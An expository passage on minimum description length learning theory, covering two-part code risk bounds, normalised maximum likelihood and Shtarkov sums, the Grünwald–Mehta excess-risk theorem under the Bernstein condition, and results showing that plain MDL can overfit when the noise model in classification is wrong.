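Suppose all we know about p is that it is a smooth density on an interval. No fixed number of parameters describes every such density, so the list must grow with the sample. Brinda and Klusowski describe the general method. Choose N densities such that every density in the class is within ε² of one of them in KL divergence, and give each a codeword of log N bits. The risk bound is then at most

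ε² + (2 log N)/m.

For densities that stay above a fixed positive constant and have s derivatives within fixed bounds, log N grows like ε^(−1/s). The two terms balance when ε² is of order m^(−2s/(2s+1)), which gives a rate of m^(−2/3) for one derivative and m^(−4/5) for two. This is the minimax rate, meaning that no estimator has a better worst-case rate over the class.

The logarithmic factor does not appear here. Zhang explains that in the worst case for such large classes, describing a density among its near neighbours takes about as many bits as describing it in the whole class, so counting the full description length adds few unnecessary bits.

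### Competing with a learner that knows the right subclass

The learner rarely knows how many parameters or how much smoothness to assume. A two-part code can include this choice by first specifying a subclass j, using L(j) bits, and then a distribution within it. The index for the combined list is at most the index for subclass j plus L(j)/m, and this holds for every j at once. Barron and Cover concluded that MDL converges nearly as fast as an estimator that is given the true subclass.

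Not knowing the right subclass in advance often raises the risk bound only slightly. If L(j) is 7 bits, the bound at λ = 2 rises by 0.0014 for 10,000 outcomes. The increase is larger when there are many subclasses of the same size. For example, choosing which 10 of 1,000 possible terms to include in a model takes about 78 bits, more than the 66 bits for the values of their coefficients. The bound is also relative to a two-part estimator for the known subclass, so it still includes a logarithmic factor in a parametric family.

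Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* applies this reasoning to networks with one hidden layer. With N hidden units and r inputs, the approximation error is of order C²/N, where C measures how quickly the target function oscillates. Describing the weights adds a term of order (N·r·log m)/m. The sum is smallest when N is about C·√(m/(r log m)), and the mean squared error is then of order C·√((r log m)/m). MDL attains a similar bound even when C is unknown, by choosing the number of units from the data. The power of m in the bound stays the same as the number of inputs grows, whereas for many classical methods it gets worse. However, C can be very large for functions of many inputs.

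### What can go wrong at the plain code length

The proof fails at λ = 1 because the estimator has a real weakness there. Zhang constructs a list of distributions on which plain MDL often chooses badly even though the index of resolvability is very small. The true distribution p is uniform over a very large number of points and has a two-bit description. The list also contains 2^m distributions, each uniform over a randomly chosen half of the points, with descriptions of about m + 0.4 bits.

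A given half contains all m sampled points with probability about 2^(−m). Since there are 2^m halves, the chance that at least one contains the whole sample is about 63%. Such a half gives every sampled point twice its true probability, which saves m bits on the data. Its description is m − 1.6 bits longer than that of p, so its total code length is 1.6 bits shorter and plain MDL selects it over p. Its divergence D from p is 1 bit, however large m is, while the index is at most 2/m. With λ = 2, the extra description would count as 2m − 3.2 bits, and the learner would choose p for m ≥ 4.

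The list in this example changes with the sample size. Zhang adds that a similar construction makes plain MDL inconsistent in Hellinger distance even though the index tends to zero. The MDL estimates still converge in a weaker sense, in that the probability q̂ gives to any event fixed in advance approaches the true one. The wrong half in the example contains about half of almost any large set of points, so it gives such a set nearly the right probability.

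Plain MDL recovers the rate of the index if the code satisfies a stricter version of Kraft's inequality. Zhang shows that it is enough for

Σ 2^(−s|q|)

to be finite for some s below 1, with a list and code that do not change with m. This prevents very many distributions from having descriptions as short as Kraft's inequality allows. The code for the positive integers with about 2 log j + 1 bits for j meets the condition for any s above 1/2. In Zhang's example the sum grows exponentially with m.

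### The total error over a long sequence

One can sum the errors after every outcome instead of measuring only the error after m outcomes. Poland and Hutter (2006) do this in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* for coins whose true heads probability θ is on a countable list. After each flip, the learner estimates θ with plain MDL, and its loss is the squared difference between the estimate and θ. The expected total loss over an infinite sequence is at most a constant times 2^|θ|.

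A Bayes mixture predicts with an average of all the coins, weighted by how well they have fit so far. Its expected total error is at most |θ| ln 2. As with the Bayes learner's mistakes in classification, the bound holds because the mixture never uses more than |θ| extra bits in total.

MDL's total loss can grow exponentially with description length, as its upper bound allows. Suppose there are 2^N coins, each with an N-bit description. The true coin is fair, and the others have heads probabilities 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the last. Poland and Hutter prove that MDL's total loss is then at least (2^N − 5)/84. For N = 20 this is about 12,500, while the mixture's total loss is at most 14.

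Different wrong coins are plausible alternatives at different stages. A coin at distance t from 1/2 remains hard to rule out for about 1/t² flips and adds t² to the loss each time it is chosen, so its total contribution is roughly constant. But most of the total loss comes extremely late. After a million flips, only about ten of the wrong coins have contributed, and the last ones contribute only after more flips than anyone could make.

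The result is therefore compatible with the rates above. Poland and Hutter show that the expected loss after m flips is still of order |θ|/m. A finite total expected loss implies that the estimates converge to θ with probability 1, and it limits how often errors of a given size can occur. A bound of |θ|/m implies neither, because its sum over all m is infinite.

The total loss is large mainly when many coins close to the true one have short descriptions. The length of the true coin's own description matters less. If every coin within 2^(−j) of θ needs a description whose length grows in proportion to j, the total falls to the order of |θ|. Binary fractions with the usual codes satisfy this condition. In Poland and Hutter's simulations with such a code, MDL's total loss was at most about half of |θ|, much lower than the constant in their proof would suggest. For models in which outcomes depend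 on earlier ones, however, the total can grow in proportion to the number of outcomes from the start.

### Penalties on continuous parameters

Statisticians usually optimise over continuous parameters rather than over a grid. Barron and colleagues show that the risk bound can still hold if each continuous model f is close to some model on a countable list, and the penalty on f is at least twice that model's description length plus a term for the difference between the two. The learner never uses the list, which appears only in the proof.

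The main example is the ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of a model's coefficients. It has the same kind of risk guarantee as a code length, although it does not resemble one. The logarithm of the model's density is a weighted sum of functions from a finite dictionary, up to a normalising constant. The proof relies on a close model with a short description, obtained by drawing functions at random from the dictionary in proportion to their coefficients and averaging them. Each draw takes about log P bits to record, where P is the size of the dictionary, counting each function and its negative separately. If V is the sum of the absolute coefficients, after scaling the functions to have a maximum of 1, the risk is of order V·√((log P)/m). For V = 1, P = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the bound is about 0.06 bits.

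Sabyasachi Chatterjee and Barron extended the method to other kinds of penalised likelihood. Brinda and Klusowski summarise the results, which cover networks of dependent Gaussian variables with an ℓ1 penalty and linear regression with a penalty on either the number or the size of the coefficients. These extensions assume that the true distribution belongs to the model or, for regression, that the errors are Gaussian.

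Grünwald and Roos loosen the requirement on the weights instead. A prior π must have a total weight of at most 1, but they define MDL estimators for any non-negative weights v(q) such that

Σ max over q of [q(S)·v(q)], where the sum runs over all possible samples S,

is finite. Every prior satisfies this condition. So do equal weights of 1 on all coins with heads probabilities between 0 and 1, which makes the maximum likelihood estimate for a coin an MDL estimate too. The logarithm of the sum also serves as a complexity measure for the whole model, through the normalised maximum likelihood code.

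The risk bound for two-part codes holds even if p is far from every distribution on the list, but the guarantee is weaker. Suppose KL(p‖q) is 0.1 bits for the best q on the list. For large samples, the bound limits D(p, q̂) to about 0.1 bits. D is roughly half the KL divergence for similar distributions, so KL(p‖q̂) may be about 0.2 bits, twice the value for the best q. Brinda and Klusowski cite examples in which the estimator with a doubled penalty never converges to the best distribution on the list. Two-part codes for noisy labels have the same problem when the errors depend on the input.

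### Regression and a simple neural network

Takeishi and Takeuchi (2024), in *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models with Application*, apply the theory to networks with far more weights than examples. Their network has r inputs and one hidden layer of M units with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, so the learner estimates only the M output weights. Coding each output weight to the usual precision gives a bound of order (M log m)/m for m examples, which is useless when M is as large as m.

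However, most changes to the weights hardly affect the output. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the output distribution responds to a change in each direction. Under certain conditions, r(r + 3)/2 directions account for about 97% of the total response. Takeishi and Takeuchi's code encodes only the weights' components in these directions and sets the other components to zero, so the main term of the bound is of order (r² log m)/m, regardless of the number of hidden units.

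With r = 10 inputs, there are 65 important directions. For λ = 2 and m = 10,000, they contribute about 0.09 bits to the bound. Coding all the weights of a network with 10,000 hidden units would contribute about 13 bits. The general regression bound also contains a term for the directions the code ignores, and this term does not shrink as m grows unless the code includes more directions. The result assumes that the true weight vector has length at most 1 and that the noise is Gaussian. It also does not cover training the hidden layer, so the model is linear in every parameter the learner estimates.

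## One complexity measure for coding, empirical risk minimisation and Bayesian learning

A two-part code must specify one distribution from a list, so it must round continuous parameters and may use bits to separate distributions that are hard to distinguish with the available sample. A code built from the whole class avoids both problems. Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, start from such a code and obtain MDL-style bounds for a class of predictors under any bounded loss. The bounds apply to ERM, Bayesian learners and learners that minimise a penalised loss.

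### Normalised maximum likelihood

The class of all coins, for example, contains one distribution for each heads probability. Once we have seen a sample S, we can find the distribution q in the class that gives it the highest probability, max q(S). If we had known that distribution in advance, we could have coded S in log(1/max q(S)) bits. No single code is this short on every sample, because the values of max q(S), summed over all possible samples, exceed 1. The regret of a code on S is the number of bits it uses beyond log(1/max q(S)).

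In 1987 the information theorist Yuri Shtarkov found the code with the smallest worst-case regret. It divides each of the highest probabilities by their total, which gives the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution:

p(S) = max q(S)/Z, where Z = Σ max q(S′), summed over all possible samples S′ of size m.

The total Z is the Shtarkov sum. The NML code has regret log Z on every sample. Any other distribution gives some sample a lower probability than NML does, so its regret on that sample is above log Z.

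For two coin tosses, the numbers are as follows:

| Sample | Best heads probability | Highest probability | NML probability | Code length in bits | Regret in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| HT | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| TH | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| TT | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Here Z = 2.5 and log Z ≈ 1.32 bits. For a smooth class with k parameters, log Z grows like (k/2) log m, plus a constant that depends on the class. For coins it is about ½ log m + 0.33, or 7.0 bits at m = 10,000. A good two-part code comes close to this, but Grünwald points out that in practice people often use much cruder ones.

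Grünwald also shows that, for a finite class, Z is the number of distributions minus the sum, over all of them, of the probability that a sample from one is more probable under another. For two coins with heads probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, log Z is about 0.14 bits after one toss and 0.75 bits after 100, and it approaches 1 bit as the sample grows. A two-part code with a uniform prior uses 1 bit to name the coin at every sample size.

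For classifiers with noise-free labels, the Shtarkov sum Z is the number of labellings of the inputs that the class can produce. This is because each predictor gives probability 1 to its own labelling and 0 to all others, so the highest probability is 1 for every labelling the class can produce. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, log Z is at most d log(m + 1). *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026) counts the distinct predictors exactly for some classes of logical rules. Z equals this count when every two predictors differ on at least one of the inputs. In one of the paper's examples, on data about Florentine families, a learner can choose among 2^40 sets of rules, but these lead to only 4,104 different sets of conclusions. Specifying a set of rules takes 40 bits, while log Z is at most about 12 bits.

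### Turning a loss into probability models

If even h* makes mistakes, a noise-free model gives the observed labels probability zero. Grünwald and Mehta therefore convert each predictor into a softer distribution over examples. Let R_h(z) be the loss of h on example z minus the loss of h*. In classification this is 1 if only h errs, −1 if only h* errs, and 0 otherwise. With p for the source distribution and η for a positive number, define

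q_h(z) = p(z)·2^(−η·R_h(z))/c(h),

where c(h) is the average of 2^(−η·R_h(z)) over the source. If η = 1, an example that only h gets wrong has half its original probability, and one that only h* gets wrong has twice its original probability, before the division by c(h). The number η is thus an exchange rate between errors and bits. Grünwald and Mehta write n for the sample size and use natural logarithms and powers of e, which changes only the scale of η.

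Since R is zero for h*, the distribution converted from h* is exactly p. The converted class is therefore always well specified, whatever produces the errors of h*. However, the converted distributions depend on the unknown source, so they can appear only in the analysis, and the learner never computes them.

For a learner that returns ĥ on sample S, the Shtarkov sum becomes

Z = Σ q_ĥ(S), summed over all samples S, with ĥ chosen anew for each.

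The learner's complexity is (log Z)/η. Dividing by η converts bits into training errors. This complexity is never larger than the complexity of the NML code for the whole class, which uses the largest q_h(S) for each sample.

### The excess-risk theorem

Grünwald and Mehta first bound a substitute for the excess error, the annealed excess error

A(h) = −(1/η) log c(h).

With probability at least 1 − δ,

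A(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) − L_S(h*) + (log Z + log(1/δ))/(ηm).

The first difference measures fit and the last term measures complexity. For ERM over a class that contains h*, the fit term is at most zero, so only the complexity term remains.

The proof resembles the one for two-part codes. By the definition of q_h, the ratio of the converted probability to the true one is

q_ĥ(S)/p(S) = 2^(ηm·[A(ĥ) − L_S(ĥ) + L_S(h*)]).

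Averaging this ratio over samples from p gives Σ q_ĥ(S), which is Z. The ratio divided by Z therefore has an average of 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηm gives the theorem. The proof for two-part codes used Kraft's inequality to show that a similar average is at most 1. Here the average equals 1, so this step does not loosen the bound.

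What remains is to get from A(h) to the excess error, which is larger. Let ε be the excess error of h, and let D be the probability that h and h* disagree on a new input. For small η,

A(h) ≈ ε − 0.35·η·D.

If h and h* disagree often while their error rates are nearly equal, A(h) can be negative, and an upper bound on it then does not constrain ε. A smaller η fixes this but enlarges the complexity term, which has η in the denominator. The best η depends on how D is related to ε.

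### The Bernstein condition

The Bernstein condition describes this relation. It requires that, for some B and some β between 0 and 1, every predictor in the class satisfies

average of R_h(z)² ≤ B·(average of R_h(z))^β.

In binary classification, R_h(z)² is 1 exactly when h and h* disagree, so the condition becomes D ≤ B·ε^β. A predictor that often disagrees with h* must then be noticeably worse than it.

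To see the effect on the rate, choose η small enough that 0.35·η·D is at most ε/2. An η of order ε^(1−β)/B does this. If the complexity in bits is C = log Z, the theorem for ERM gives ε/2 ≤ C/(ηm), ignoring δ. Substituting η and solving for ε yields an excess error of order

(B·C/m)^(1/(2−β)).

For fixed C this is 1/√m at β = 0 and 1/m at β = 1.

The condition always holds with β = 0, because D is at most 1. It holds with β = 1 in the realizable setting, where disagreeing with h* means making an error. It also holds with β = 1 if each label is h*'s prediction, flipped with probability α. Each disagreement then adds 1 − 2α to the error on average, so B = 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.25 when α = 0.1 and 10 when α = 0.45. For squared loss over a convex class of bounded functions, the condition holds with β = 1 regardless of the noise.

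An intermediate case arises when labels become less reliable near the boundary. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the best threshold is at 1/2, and the label of an input at distance s from it matches the best threshold's prediction with probability 1/2 + s. A threshold moved by t disagrees with the best one on a fraction t of the inputs but raises the error by only t². So D = √ε, β = 1/2, and for fixed C the rate is m^(−2/3).

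Any finite class with a single best predictor satisfies the condition with β = 1, but B may be very large. If another predictor disagrees with h* on half the inputs and its risk is only 0.001 higher, B must be at least 500. This is why a fast rate under the Bernstein condition does not contradict the lower bounds for agnostic learning, which let the source change with the sample size.

### Rademacher complexity

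To make the theorem useful for ERM, we need a bound on Z. Grünwald and Mehta get one from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Draw m random signs σ_i, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions G is the average, over signs and samples, of

max over g in G of |(1/m)·Σ σ_i·g(z_i)|.

For classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, and without the absolute value, this equals 1 minus twice the average lowest training error that the class can reach on coin-flip labels.

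Thresholds on two inputs can fit three of the four labellings perfectly and make one error on the fourth. The lowest error rate averages 1/8, so the Rademacher complexity in this version is 3/4. If each predictor gives the label it predicts twice the probability of the other label, the same error counts give a Shtarkov sum of (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/(3/2)² ≈ 1.56, whose logarithm is 0.64 bits. Both measures average over all possible labellings, but the Rademacher complexity uses the smallest number of errors, while the Shtarkov sum uses an exponential function of that number. Grünwald had noticed this similarity in a 2007 book, and the 2017 theorem turns it into a precise bound.

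The theorem first considers a small class, in which any two predictors disagree with probability at most r². It states that the complexity (log Z)/η is at most

6m·(Rademacher complexity of the loss differences) + a constant times m·η·r².

The loss differences are relative to a fixed member h₀ of the class. The proof writes Z as the average, over samples from q_h₀, of the largest ratio q_h(S)/q_h₀(S). For each h, the logarithm of q_h(S)/q_h₀(S) is negative on average, so the ratio can be large only through a chance fluctuation in the total losses. Talagrand's inequality shows that the largest fluctuation in the class stays close to its average. The proof then uses a second sample and random signs to bound that average by the Rademacher complexity.

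A large class must first be divided into small cells. Let N be the number of cells. The largest q_h(S) in the whole class is at most the sum of the largest values in the cells, so

complexity of the class ≤ (log N)/η + the largest complexity of any cell.

This is the length of a two-part description that first names a cell and then uses the NML code within it. The covering number of a class is the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover it, and the logarithm of that number is the entropy of the class. Smaller cells leave less room for fitting noise, but there are more of them, so naming one takes a longer code.

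*Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) extends the Shtarkov sum to predictions made one at a time, where inputs may depend on earlier outcomes, and relates it to a sequential version of Rademacher complexity.

### Rates for small and large classes

For a class of VC dimension d, the entropy at radius r is of order d log(1/r). Cells with r² of about d/m give a complexity of order (d log(m/d))/η. With the Bernstein condition, the excess error of ERM is then of order

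(B·d·log(m/d)/m)^(1/(2−β)).

Ignoring B and other constants, the values for d = 10 and m = 10,000 are as follows:

| β | Example | Rate without the logarithm | Rate from the coding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing assumed | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | labels unreliable near the boundary | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 1 | no noise, or random flips | 0.001 | 0.010 |

At β = 0 the classical rate for ERM is √(d/m), so the logarithm in the coding bound is unnecessary. In the realizable case, the logarithm can be necessary for ERM, as an earlier section showed. Grünwald and Mehta acknowledge that Nikita Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke have tighter bounds for random flips and similar bounded noise.

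The results are stronger for larger classes, whose entropy grows like r^(−2ρ) for some ρ between 0 and 1. The excess error of ERM is then of order

m^(−1/(2 − β + βρ)).

This rate has no logarithmic factor. It is 1/√m at β = 0 and m^(−1/(1+ρ)) at β = 1. For regression on functions of one variable with two bounded derivatives, ρ = 1/4, so the rate at β = 1 is m^(−4/5), the same power of m as for smooth densities.

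Some classes of classifiers with infinite VC dimension also qualify. For example, convex regions in a square with evenly spread inputs have ρ = 1/2, and the rate at β = 1 is m^(−2/3). No learner could achieve this rate for every input distribution, because convex regions can label points on a circle in every possible way. The guarantee depends on the input distribution through a slightly stricter kind of entropy, which uses pairs of functions that bound the predictors from below and above.

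For classifiers, these rates match the optimal rates Alexandre Tsybakov and others had found. For other bounded losses, they are the best that Grünwald and Mehta knew of for ERM, and they are optimal for convex classes under losses such as squared error. With squared error and a non-convex class, methods that combine predictors can do better than ERM.

### Bayesian and penalised learners

The same theorem covers learners that use a prior. Grünwald and Mehta multiply each term of the Shtarkov sum by a weight w, which they call a luckiness function because the bound improves if the sample has a large w. When the learner returns a single predictor, the complexity is (log Z_w − log w)/η, where Z_w is the weighted sum. Each luckiness function corresponds, up to a scale factor, to one code for samples, so every code gives its own bound on the excess error. Setting w = 1 gives the NML code.

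For a learner that returns a distribution Q over predictors, choose w = π(h)/Q(h). The weighted sum is then at most 1, and the complexity is at most KL(Q‖Π)/η, the term from PAC-Bayes bounds. If Q puts all its weight on one predictor, this is |h|/η. The smallest sum of fit and complexity comes from the generalised Bayesian posterior, which gives each predictor a weight proportional to

π(h)·2^(−η·m·L_S(h)).

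If the Bernstein condition holds and the learner's average training error is no higher than that of h*, the excess error is of order (KL(Q‖Π)/m)^(1/(2−β)).

An ordinary prior does not give a useful bound for every class of finite VC dimension. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, cite Roi Livni and Shay Moran's result for a class where it fails. For any learner, there is a realizable source on which, whatever the prior, either the KL term is arbitrarily large or the learner's error is above 1/4. Grünwald and colleagues avoid this problem by using a pool of 2m examples, as in the earlier codes for labels. The prior may depend on the pool but not on how it is split. The KL term is then at most d log(2m) for a suitable version of ERM, or 143 bits for d = 10 and m = 10,000. For a compression scheme that keeps k examples, it is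 at most k log(2m). Both terms give fast rates under the Bernstein condition.

A penalised learner minimises its total training loss plus Γ(h)/η, where Γ is any penalty. With w = 2^(−Γ(ĥ)), the sum of fit and complexity becomes

min over h of [m·(L_S(h) − L_S(h*)) + Γ(h)/η] + (log Z_w)/η.

If Γ(h) = |h|, Kraft's inequality makes the last term at most zero. Barron and Cover's bound is the special case where the loss is coding loss and η = 1/2. Other penalties, such as the ℓ1 penalty, still require a bound on Z_w, which Grünwald and Mehta leave to future work.

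They do work out a two-part MDL rule for choosing among several classes. The learner finds the ERM predictor in each class and picks the class k that minimises

training errors + (L(k) + log Z_k)/η,

where L(k) is the number of bits that name the class and Z_k is its Shtarkov sum. Its excess error has the same rate as that of ERM in the best class, even if the list of classes is infinite. The learner can't compute Z_k without knowing the source, but an upper bound based on the VC dimension or the entropy works as well. Choosing η is harder, because its best value depends on the unknown β. Grünwald and Mehta suggest learning it from the data with Grünwald's "safe Bayes" algorithm.

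### Meir and Merhav's bounds

Two decades earlier, Meir and Merhav (1995), in *On the Stochastic Complexity of Learning Realizable and Unrealizable Rules*, studied the code length of labels when the class may not contain the true rule. A fixed function determines every label, so any errors of h* are systematic. The code averages over a prior on the class and adds η bits for each error. The resulting code length is the stochastic complexity, which Meir and Merhav measure in nats.

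For a class with finitely many parameters and finite VC dimension, they prove that the average code length per label tends to

η·L* + log(1 + 2^(−η)) bits.

With k parameters, the additional code length at sample size m is at most about (k/s)·(log m)/m bits per label. The number s describes how the error grows near the best predictor, with s = 1 for linear growth and s = 2 for quadratic growth. A matching lower bound holds in the realizable case. In the unrealizable case, the paper's lower bound has the wrong limit, and the paper warns against using the approximation behind it, which was common in statistical physics.

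The shortest code uses η = log((1 − L*)/L*), at which the limit is H(L*), the entropy in the plain MDL objective. For L* = 0.10, the best η is 3.2 bits per error and the code takes 0.47 bits per label. At η = 10 it takes 1.0 bit, no less than sending the raw labels. But ERM corresponds to an infinite η, so Meir and Merhav conclude that the best compression and the best prediction require different strategies when the class does not contain the true rule. The difference matters less in a class of finite VC dimension, because at any fixed positive η nearly all the posterior weight eventually goes to predictors whose error is close to the lowest, provided the prior gives such predictors some weight.

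### Limits of the coding analysis

The published constants are large. Suppose a 200-bit predictor fits all the labels, with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. With the loss rescaled as the theorem requires, Grünwald and Mehta's result bounds the error by 0.17, 12 times the Occam bound of 0.014. The step from A(h) to the excess error also needs a bounded loss, though the theorem about A(h) does not. Because β is usually unknown, the learner cannot compute the fast-rate bound from the data. Bounds based on local Rademacher complexity, which is measured only over predictors with low error, can be computed, but their derivation is more complicated.

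A more important limit for MDL is that ERM does not use η. The code appears only in the proof, where we can choose η to suit the source, and ERM achieves the best resulting convergence rate without needing η as an input. An MDL learner must fix its exchange rate in advance. At a training error of 10%, plain MDL allows up to 3.2 bits per error, whereas Grünwald and Mehta's bound for classification uses at most 0.36. When β = 0, their bound uses an η of order √(C/m), which shrinks as the sample grows, as the exchange rate in SRM does.

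For probability models with coding loss, η = 1 gives plain MDL. The theorem still holds there but gives no useful bound on the error, for the same reason that the risk bound for two-part codes gives none at λ = 1. If the class contains the true distribution, an MDL estimator is sure to converge to it when the estimator's complexity at some η below 1 grows more slowly than m. The same condition at η = 1 is not sufficient, which Grünwald and Roos call ironic because that value is closest to the original idea of MDL.

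## How heavily to weigh complexity when labels are noisy

Minimizing the plain code length (plain MDL, λ = 1) has a similar weakness in classification. Its error approaches the error L* of the best predictor within one class of finite VC dimension, but over a class of infinite VC dimension it can level off well above L*, however many examples the learner sees.

### One good predictor among infinitely many bad ones

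Zhu and Srebro construct a source on which this happens. Each input is an infinite string of bits, numbered from 0, and predictor h_i outputs bit i. The label is a fair coin flip. Bit 0 differs from the label with probability L*, and every other bit differs from it with a larger probability L′. Given the label, the bits are independent. The good predictor is therefore h_0, with error L*, and every other predictor has error L′.

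The code gives h_0 a codeword of log 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The length of the codeword for h_i grows only slightly faster than log i, about as slowly as Kraft's inequality allows.

Any particular bad predictor fits all m training labels with probability (1 − L′)^m. Since the list is infinite, some bad predictor fits them all, and the first to do so has an index of around (1 − L′)^(−m). Its codeword takes about m·log(1/(1 − L′)) bits, and it has no errors to list. The good predictor takes almost nothing to state, but listing its errors takes about m·H(L*) bits. For large m, plain MDL therefore picks a bad predictor if

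log(1/(1 − L′)) < H(L*).

When L* = 0.10, L′ = 0.25 and m = 10,000, the total description length for h_0 is about 4,690 bits. The first bad predictor that fits the sample perfectly has an index of around 2^4,150 and a codeword of about 4,175 bits. MDL chooses it because it saves about 500 bits, and then errs on 25% of new examples instead of 10%. With a million examples the saving is about 54,000 bits, so more data make the wrong choice more certain. Shortening the codeword for h_0 would save at most 3.3 bits, which is too little to change the choice.

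This class has infinite VC dimension because, for any k, it shatters some set of k inputs. We can choose the inputs so that each of the 2^k possible labellings appears at one of the bit positions 1 to 2^k.

### Grünwald and Langford's lower bound

Grünwald and Langford first proved that this failure occurs in 2004, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. In their construction, each example is either easy or hard. All the bad predictors are correct on easy examples and guess independently on hard ones. If their error is L′, a fraction 2L′ of the examples must be hard, so a bad predictor fits all m labels with probability of about 2^(−2L′m). The codeword for one that does takes about 2L′m bits, and plain MDL prefers it to the best predictor, whose error is L*, whenever L′ is below H(L*)/2. The gap between H(L*)/2 and L* is largest, at 0.16, when L*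 = 0.2. The best predictor then errs 20% of the time, while MDL's error can be close to 36%.

The failure occurs on one fixed source for all large sample sizes m. Showing that, for every sample size, MDL fails on some source would be much easier, since that is true of any learner.

The hard examples also mislead a Bayes learner that takes a weighted vote. A vote among many independent predictors that are each right 75% of the time would almost always be right, so the source with independent bits would not mislead this learner. Grünwald and Langford make the bad predictors slightly worse than guessing on hard examples, so the vote is wrong on those examples too.

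The paper also proves an upper bound of H(L*) on the voting learner's error rate, averaged over a long sequence of predictions. Each mistake means that the learner gave the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so coding that label took at least one bit. The whole sequence takes at most about |h*| + m·H(L*) bits, so the learner makes at most about that many mistakes. The paper gives no upper bound for MDL itself.

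The size of the failure depends on how fast the codewords lengthen. If h_i takes about c·log i bits, the perfect fit takes c times as many bits to describe, and the argument works only for L′ below H(L*)/(2c). The code for the integers used earlier has c = 2, so the limit is 0.117 for L* = 0.10, barely above L*. For L* = 0.20 the limit is below L*, so the argument doesn't establish a failure. But H rises so steeply from zero that for every c, plain MDL still fails when L* is small enough.

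The failure comes from the fit term, which assumes that errors are random flips, independent of the input. If no predictor in the class has errors of this kind, the model is misspecified. In these sources, a vote over the other bits may predict better than h_0, so h_0 is arguably a poor standard. Grünwald and Langford therefore describe a variant in which h_0 is always right on easy examples and errs with probability L*/(2L′) on hard ones. For L* = 0.10 and L′ = 0.23, 46% of examples are hard and h_0 is wrong on about 22% of those. No function of the input predicts better than h_0 in this variant, but plain MDL still picks a bad predictor because the errors of h_0 depend on the input.

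It is less clear how often this failure matters in practice. Grünwald and Langford argue that people who build classifiers rarely know where the noise comes from, so they often use a wrong noise model. They concede that Bayesian users of decision trees usually estimate a separate noise rate for each leaf, which avoids the problem but requires a much larger set of models. They prove the failure only for certain codes, and a code designed for a real problem may not fail this way. Still, the choice of code matters even with unlimited data if the noise model is wrong, whereas almost any code works with enough data if the model is correct.

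### The exact limiting error

With a penalty weight λ, the learning rule chooses the perfect fit on the source with independent bits whenever L′ is below 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ). Zhu and Srebro prove that for λ ≤ 1, no source or code can lead to a limiting error above this threshold.

Their proof starts from the KL form of the Occam bound. Let ĥ be the predictor that MDL chooses, p its training error and q its population error. If p ≥ q, there is no overfitting to worry about. Otherwise, leaving out terms that vanish as m grows, KL(p‖q) ≤ |ĥ|/m. Multiplying by λ and adding H(p) to both sides gives

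λ·KL(p‖q) + H(p) ≤ λ|ĥ|/m + H(p).

The right-hand side is the MDL objective divided by m. Since ĥ minimises the objective, it is at most λ|h*|/m + H(L_S(h*)), which tends to H(L*). In the limit,

λ·KL(p‖q) + H(p) ≤ H(L*).

To get a bound that does not depend on p, we take the value of p that makes the left-hand side smallest. At λ = 1, the left-hand side equals p·log(1/q) + (1 − p)·log(1/(1 − q)). For q below 1/2 this increases with p, so the smallest value is at p = 0. For λ below 1 the minimum is at p = 0 as well. Since KL(0‖q) = log(1/(1 − q)), the inequality becomes

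λ·log(1/(1 − q)) ≤ H(L*), or q ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ).

The worst case is therefore a predictor that fits every training label. The source with independent bits provides such a predictor, so the upper and lower bounds agree.

For L* = 0.10, H(L*) is 0.469 bits. At λ = 1 the limiting error is 0.278, compared with 0.234 from Grünwald and Langford's lower bound. The limiting error reaches 1/2 at λ = 0.469, and for smaller λ the learner can do worse than random guessing.

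For λ ≤ 1, the expected error after m examples exceeds the limit by at most a constant times |h*|/m + (1/λ)·√((log m)³/m). This bound is uniform, but the limit is not the optimal error.

### Penalty weights above 1

When λ is greater than 1, a bad predictor that fits the sample perfectly may need too long a codeword for MDL to select it, but one with a partial fit can still have a lower total than the good predictor h_0. Let λ = 2, L* = 0.10, L′ = 0.16 and m = 10,000. A bad predictor with a perfect fit has a codeword of more than 2,500 bits, which doubles to over 5,000, more than the 4,690 for h_0. But a bad predictor with 350 training errors appears much earlier in the list, and its codeword takes only about 1,180 bits. Doubling these and adding nearly 2,200 bits for the errors gives about 4,550 bits, so MDL selects this predictor over h_0.

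The limiting error for λ > 1 comes from the same inequality, but the worst p now lies between 0 and q. Zhu and Srebro's formula simplifies to the value of q, at most 1/2, that solves

−(λ − 1)·log(q^s + (1 − q)^s) = H(L*), where s = λ/(λ − 1).

Some values of the worst-case limit are as follows:

| λ | L* = 0.01 | L* = 0.10 | L* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.478 | 0.705 |
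| 1 | 0.054 | 0.278 | 0.457 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.166 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.0125 | 0.110 | 0.309 |

For any fixed λ ≥ 1, the limit is below 1/2 whenever L* is, so overfitting is tempered. For λ < 1, the limit is below 1/2 only if H(L*) is less than λ. At λ = 0.5, for example, L* must be below 0.11.

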